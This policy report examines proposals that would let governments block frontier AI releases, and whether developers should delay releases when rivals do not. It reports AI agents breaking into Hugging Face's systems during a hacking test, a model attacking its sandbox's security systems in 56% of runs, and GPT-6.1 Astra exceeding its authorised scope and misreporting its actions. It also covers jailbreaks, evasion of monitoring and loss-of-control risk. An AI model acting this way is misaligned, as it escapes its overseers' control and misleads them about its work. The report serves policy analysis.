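# Government power to block frontier AI releases, and whether a developer should delay when its rivals do not

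## How frontier models are tested and released, and what reciprocity means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define the category by the computing power used to train the model or by the developer's revenue. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to a few chosen customers, to the public, or as files anyone can download. Developers test their models before release because abilities that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone attack a power grid or grow a pathogen.

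The decision to release a frontier model raises two disputes. The first is whether an agency or a court should be able to stop the release of a model that fails a safety test. The second is whether a developer has good reason to hold a model back when its competitors may release theirs anyway.

### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, went through most of the stages at which someone can stop a model. The earliest stage is training. During a hacking test, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI held back a large training run for longer, until August 28.

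Next the developer's own staff start using the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, which is above High in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules. It also introduced a behaviour test that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents. At this stage the company itself enforces any stop, and a government power over releases would not apply, even though the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and not through a customer.

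The developer also runs its own tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws, with no hints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the browser version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. After 12 more hours, Astra had an attack on the official release. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

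Outside testers had access before release too. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone would suggest a lower danger rating than the one OpenAI gave Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested biological knowledge and safeguards. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. The US government also reviewed Astra, under a voluntary scheme that can give officials up to 30 days of access. "But we of course did it," OpenAI's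 chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

OpenAI made the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

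Developers usually release frontier models in tiers. Most users got Astra with strict safeguards, while OpenAI opened its advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to security professionals through its Daybreak Blue programme. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit under the strict safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. Two months earlier it had released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

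The US government has intervened both before and after models became generally available. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, and around 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

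Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30.

That kind of reversal is possible only when the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies, so the developer can stop the release only before publication. OpenAI did not publish Astra's weights. When it delayed an earlier open-weight model in 2025, Aidan Clark, the vice president who led the work, said "our bar for an open source model is high" (Samaa TV, *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*).

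### What the tests measure

A test of dangerous ability measures what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. Testers therefore often switch the protections off, or use a version of the model that does not refuse. One such test has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22%. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI treats results like these as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might draw out more ability.

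A test of safeguards measures how hard it is to make a model use that ability. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests disguised to get past its training, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed those requests to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra.

The remaining kind of test checks whether an unsupervised model will take a forbidden shortcut when nobody has told it to misbehave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of one set of runs, and that Astra never did. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its results.

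Tests of ability and tests of behaviour can give different results. Astra had the most dangerous hacking ability OpenAI had yet recorded, but OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards and the behaviour good enough. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on behaviour. Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done during a task. A rule that considered only ability might have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra's release, and one that blocked every model above some level of ability would have stopped Astra as well.

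Developers mostly aim these tests at four risks:

- **Cyberattack.** A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal.
- **Biological weapons.** OpenAI's High level means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical means that it could help an expert make a dangerous new one, or do the whole job without people. OpenAI treats Astra as High.
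- **Loss of control.** An AI system might act against the wishes of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot correct. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, class this as a catastrophic risk and add that researchers still understand little about what would trigger it.
- **Automated AI research.** A model that can do its developer's research could bring still more capable models sooner and leave less time to test them. Astra fixed 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the company's threshold for High.

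Other developers draw up similar lists. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers automated AI research and alignment risk, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Delaying a release helps with risks that mostly depend on a malicious user, because it keeps the model from most such users. It helps much less with loss of control and automated research, which can begin on the developer's own computers.

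### Testing, publishing and blocking

A law can require a developer to submit its model for testing without requiring anyone to publish the results. It can also require both without giving anyone the authority to act on a bad result. People arguing about "mandatory testing" often overlook these differences, and those who agree that testing should be required may still disagree sharply about whether the government should be able to block a release.

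Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes these powers as a series of steps. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests with government, and independent bodies then run separate tests. Only later would regulators decide whether to authorise deployment, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation". A dissatisfied regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

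The US federal government has not formally gone beyond the early steps. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a framework for submitting models to the government, which Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes as voluntary. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

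Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and the administration's other steps amount to licensing in practice. The Fable 5 case at least shows that a government can block a model without any duty to test it. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards, prompted the order. The department used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners. Elsewhere, such authority is often undeveloped. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

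### Three meanings of reciprocity

Here, reciprocity means that rivals match a developer's restraint with their own. A developer that cites reciprocity as a reason to delay may mean any of three things.

A developer may hold a model back because a rival has already done so, either out of fairness or to preserve the arrangement. This reason applies only if a rival has held back first.

A developer may delay a release first in the hope that its rivals will follow, either because they feel public pressure or because its delay means they lose less ground by waiting. This reason for delaying rests on a prediction that rivals will follow, and it weakens with each month that none do.

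A developer may instead make its delay conditional, offering to hold back if its rivals do and continuing to release models until they agree. It loses little by making the offer if they refuse. Rivals must also believe the offer, which is difficult if the developer would gain most by releasing while everyone else waited.

When no competitor has delayed a release, developers can cite reciprocity for opposite decisions. A developer that wants to induce its rivals to delay should delay now, while one that offers to delay only if its rivals do should release now. If every developer waits for another to delay first, none will delay.

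A developer can also delay a release unilaterally, for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI spoke of "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient" and attached no condition about competitors.

A developer can also cite the absence of reciprocity as a reason to release. One such argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what other available models already make possible. Anthropic made this argument in a post against the stop on Fable 5, reporting that every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result. The argument also covers only abilities that rivals offer. In the same post, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and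 exploiting software flaws, so withholding it would have denied attackers some ability that rival models lacked.

Another version of the argument is that a developer that waits alone may lose customers and influence to less careful competitors, and the world gets a dangerous model anyway. Samaa TV noted that on the day OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K2, a model developers could download.

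A developer that would delay a release if its rivals did has no way to bind them. A law could bind them all at once, so the developer would no longer have to guess what its rivals will do. Anthropic asked for something close to this after the Fable 5 episode, when it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Belfield suggests enforcing such rules by letting only developers that submit to oversight buy advanced chips in large numbers. But a law creates reciprocity only among the developers it applies to, and an American statute would not by itself have delayed Kimi K2.

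## The case for letting government block a release

Supporters of a government power to block releases start from the fact that the developer decides whether to release a model and collects the revenue, while the people most exposed to a dangerous model have no part in the decision. If a model helps someone start an epidemic or cut off a city's water, most of the victims will never have used it.

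Courts can make a company pay for harm after a release, but it cannot pay more than it owns. In an invented example, a developer worth $1 trillion would earn $20 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing an epidemic that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and the release looks profitable. This argument is weaker for harms that a company could pay for in full, so it supports a power limited to catastrophes better than a power over every faulty product.

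British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee conclude in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". They list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

Irreversibility matters most for open-weight models. When a model runs only on the developer's own computers, as Fable 5 did, officials can sometimes wait for evidence of danger and still limit the damage by having the model switched off. Switching it off helps less against biological weapons, because a pathogen would keep spreading from person to person without further help from the attacker.

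Supporters also distrust a company's judgment of its own product. OpenAI had a great deal of money at stake when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure, but no American law required OpenAI to hold that model back. The British committee makes a similar point about the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on voluntary cooperation and cannot make a company act when they disagree about safety.

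The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) took up this complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders. More than a dozen other organisations signed it, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for a law under which the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards.

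Governments already keep new aircraft and medicines off the market until their makers have shown that they are safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, extends the comparison to nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. The Pentagon, for example, stations inspectors in contractors' factories rather than waiting for a weapon to fail. These comparisons show that governments commonly require approval before sale, though they don't establish that regulators can test an AI model as well as they can test an aircraft wing.

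### From transparency to a power to block

Anthropic at first asked for much less. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had changed its position.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law passed at that time could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the largest dangers. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could direct most of the compliance work to things that turned out to matter very little. Amending a statute is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

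Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules. Its earlier proposal would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of tests and safeguards when they deployed a model, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The company backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. The idea was that disclosure would produce evidence legislators could later use to write a narrower and better law.

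For Amodei, that time came with Claude Mythos Preview in April. He argues that its hacking ability proved AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. He now wants a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for the four dangers that developers already look for, from cyberattacks to automated AI research. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the government should be able to block the release or reverse it. He bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He would limit the government's power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

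Amodei's evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". By his own earlier reasoning, a legislature should wait until it knows what form a risk will take. A reader could therefore accept his case on cyberattacks and still doubt that anyone knows how to write a test for whether an AI will escape human control. Amodei answers that waiting has become too dangerous, because Congress can take several years to pass a law and he thinks AI could match a "country of geniuses" within one or two years.

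He does not want the strictest rules yet, either. He writes that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need tougher measures. The unsigned November document already treats them like nuclear material.

Anthropic's new position went well beyond existing American law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that covers events through June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Support has since spread to at least one larger company, Microsoft. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft reasons that such models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments hold sensitive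 data that private testers lack. This reasoning supports government testing, but giving government the power to act on the results is a further step.

### What the proposals would allow

Anthropic (2026) turned Amodei's idea into a procedure in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published alongside the essay. A developer tests its own models and publishes a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the developer's most capable models, asks questions and publishes a review. A government agency then examines the results. It could act in any of these situations:

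- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account".

Anthropic offers several ways to restrain the agency and leaves legislators to choose among them. One would forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of the risk and let it respond only to the situations on the list. Another would require it to sue for every remedy. In an emergency it could get a temporary order, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's framework with a plan OpenAI published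 eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block a deployment.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them if this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who found a catastrophic danger would have to report it to the department, which would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other department or agency could suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. These accounts do not list automated AI research, which the June framework covers, as a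 separate ground for a block.

The Senate draft came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

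Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier, in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if its test results were alarming. The results would help Congress decide what permanent rules to write.

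The unsigned November document would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and check the safeguards while a model was still in development.

The table compares the five designs. FLOP are the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs in training a model.

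| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^25 FLOP, if the developer has over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Frontier models | Models with the most advanced abilities | Over 10^26 operations in training | The most advanced models |
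| **Tester** | The developer and an independent evaluator | Independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register | In dispute | Department of Energy | Federal examiners inside the company |
| **Standard** | No significant risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place, and a proper evaluation | No risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Participation in testing | Safeguards that match the hazard level |
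| **Burden of proof** | Agency must identify a listed violation | Commerce must persuade a judge | Developer may have to prove reasonable steps | Developer must supply what the department requests | No rule |
| **Deadline** | Evaluator in place within 6 months of enactment | Evaluator reports a danger within 72 hours of finishing | None yet public | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | Hazard levels within 6 months |
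| **Remedy** | Fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | Court order against the release | Government block | Ban on deployment without participation; at least $1 million a day in penalties | Civil liability and penalties for concealment or recklessness; no express power to block |
| **Appeal** | Fast court review, or a court decides from the start | A judge decides from the start | Federal court | No special route | None |

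The FAA comparison fits Anthropic's own designs loosely. An aircraft maker has to convince the agency that a new design is safe before any airline can fly passengers in it. Under the draft bill, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. Evaluators also visit only periodically, and neither of Anthropic's texts clearly makes a developer wait for a verdict before each release, so a company could launch a model shortly after one evaluation and sell it for months before the next. The Senate draft would come closer to the aviation rule on the burden of proof if the final text let the commerce secretary demand evidence before a launch.

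Newer bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious as of December 4: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill is the closest to aviation regulation, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's is the least prescriptive. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

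State legislators might not wait for Congress. In November, California announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The November elections also changed the prospects of the Senate draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

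### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union already has the power to take a model off the market, though it does not require approval before release. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the law, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for a reduction in risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

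The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is also Anthropic's threshold. Officials sometimes learn of a model this way before its launch, but the provider can release it without waiting for a reply. The Commission then has to find a problem and act on it. Schiff's bill would put the government's review before the release, so a slow regulator would delay the release rather than the remedy.

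China does impose requirements before some AI services can launch publicly, but for a different purpose. Under Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures largely concern content, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". They apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a developer that only publishes weights for people abroad to download.

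### A model that could help make a biological weapon

In one hypothetical case, a model with its safeguards off gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The public version refuses such requests, the developer monitors for attempts to get around the refusals, and outside testers have found no reliable way to do so. The developer keeps the weights on well-protected computers. The case is plausible, since OpenAI already rates Astra High for biological risk.

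Anthropic's framework would probably allow the release. It counts the danger of the models "as deployed", with their safeguards working, so an evaluator who trusted the safeguards would find no violation. The agency could still step in if the evaluator had too little time to test the safeguards. But under the option that forbids the agency to use its own judgment, it could not act solely because government biologists thought the evaluator was wrong.

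The draft bill is harder to apply because press accounts of it differ. TechSpot says the power covers models that *could* cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which this model could if its safeguards failed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) says the model must "imminently risk" that harm. Under Bloomberg's wording, a judge would very likely allow the release, since nobody could show that an attack was close.

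Strong safeguards would also help the developer under the Senate draft, because they would be good evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow the release as long as the developer had taken part in the tests. Under the November document, the model would fall into a high hazard level, and examiners would check whether its protections met that level's requirements. If the protections fell short, the examiners would have no express power to keep the model off the market. In Europe, the Commission would need serious doubts about the safeguards before it could ask for better ones.

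Schiff's bill would require approval before release, so the developer would bear the burden of uncertainty by having to wait while the regulator decided. This is the bill's clearest difference from most of the other designs, which would leave that burden on the public until someone had gathered enough evidence to act. None of them would clearly block a model for its ability alone, so the decision would usually depend on how much the tester trusted the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, which suggests that such trust can be misplaced.

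The answer changes if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone could then retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody would be monitoring its use. An evaluator applying Anthropic's framework should find a significant risk. But if the evaluation came after publication, the agency would have little left to block, and a European recall would not reach copies on other people's computers. A power that works only after release is therefore least effective for open weights, where the argument from irreversibility is strongest.

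Anthropic's framework would not cover some dangerous models, because a small company that trained one cheaply could fall below both the computing threshold and the financial ones. Anthropic expects the cost of training dangerous models to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense.

### Are Anthropic's thresholds too high?

The numbers in the draft bill drew criticism as soon as they became public. TechSpot called parts of the bill "eyebrow-raising" and joked that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths were apparently not a problem. The serious objection is that a company the law would regulate has proposed a standard the government could rarely meet.

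Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill contained sensible policies and "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had openly promoted since June. The spokesperson answered the suggestion of secrecy but did not defend the numbers. A better defence is that Anthropic did not invent the numbers. Politico noted that the bill's language mirrors California's AI law, which Anthropic's framework also cites when defining catastrophic risk.

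However, the same numbers have different effects in California and in Anthropic's bill. In California, they help decide which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, so the developer has to document a model that might reach them. In Anthropic's bill, they decide whether the government can stop a release, and Commerce must prove its case to a judge. If Bloomberg's wording is right, Commerce must also show that the harm is imminent. The June framework requires only a "significant risk", so the draft bill looks narrower than the proposals it is supposed to represent.

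A high threshold prevents officials from using the power over ordinary software faults and makes it harder for them to punish a company they dislike. Amodei asked for limits of this kind in June, before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. The draft bill came four months after that order, and its ban on suspensions by other departments would protect Anthropic as well as its competitors. Congress could still lower the numerical thresholds or drop the requirement that the danger be imminent, while keeping the judge and the narrow list of dangers.

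## Testing without a power to block

OpenAI and the Trump administration favour a weaker arrangement than Anthropic's. The government would examine a frontier model early, and the developer would then decide whether to release it. OpenAI wants Congress to require the examination, while President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers decline it.

### Why leave the decision with the developer?

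An agency that has to approve every model can hold up a harmless one by being slow. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in June that the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Delay can also make people less safe, because the people who fix software need strong models too. In the June order, Trump told cybersecurity officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

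Testing is also immature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that experts still disagreed about how to measure frontier risks and how to respond to them. A regulator's main task for now was arguably to reduce that uncertainty, and it would learn more by overseeing large developers as companies than by ruling on particular models. A mistaken test result does less damage if it causes a public disagreement than if it keeps a useful product off the market. But an unreliable test can miss a dangerous model as easily as it can flag a safe one, and a developer that decides alone may rely on the same test.

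The government also lacks staff and equipment. OpenAI argues that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, needs permanent funding, faster hiring and secure computers before it takes on major new duties. The company would rather have several groups of testers than "a single institutional gatekeeper".

Supporters of this view expect a developer that ignores a bad result to face other consequences. If the results are public, a bank could see that government testers had found a serious weakness in a model and buy from another developer. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, and keeping developers liable for severe harm.

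Each of these pressures has limits. OpenAI's purchasing rule depends on whether a model has been evaluated, so a model that did badly might still qualify. Liability works poorly when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. Publication can work before anyone is hurt, but only if outsiders learn enough to understand the danger.

### The CAISI agreements

The US government began testing frontier models by agreement in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which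 houses the office. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could reject the suggestions.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified facilities.

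By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This shows that a testing office can get early access without a legal power to demand it. It is harder to tell whether developers act on the findings. NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" as an aim but gave no example of a release that a developer had changed or delayed.

### Executive Order 14409

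Trump nearly signed a stronger order, but on May 21 he rejected the draft because he worried that it would weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models.

The order he signed on June 2 is much narrower. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review has these steps:

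1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
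4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public launch may be later. The definition depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a developer that declines the review or releases a model after a bad result. Section 3(c) also prevents officials from treating the review provisions as authority for a compulsory licence. That bar applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Section 5 also gives companies no new rights to enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under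 the order if a review overran.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. They showed it to selected companies at a White House meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, Axios reported. An official defended the decision in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026): "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

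Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that officials from several parts of the administration share the review. The framework does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities or national security risks that bring a model within its scope. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers can then examine something close to the final product, but the developer has little time to fix the problems they find.

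The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the order, arguing that companies were already giving trusted defenders early access to their models and that a standard process helps the government learn of new abilities sooner. This is a good reason for early access, but early access does not require secrecy. When neither the rules nor the results are public, customers and investors cannot put pressure on a developer that ignores a warning.

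### Is the review a licence in practice?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that developers are no longer free to refuse, a case he first made in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

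Much of Conner's evidence is public. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its June 12 order, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Conner also cites the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI publicly said the government had requested and which Altman called "bad news".

Conner infers, plausibly, that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An anonymous AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", as The Next Web (2026) reported. OpenAI said instead that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI could have had both motives, and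 no public document shows how much the threat mattered.

The order against Fable 5, which followed the Amazon researchers' report, shows that officials will stop a released model that worries them, but not that they will punish a developer for declining a review. No developer appears to have openly refused a review and released its model anyway. Conner therefore goes too far in writing that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests".

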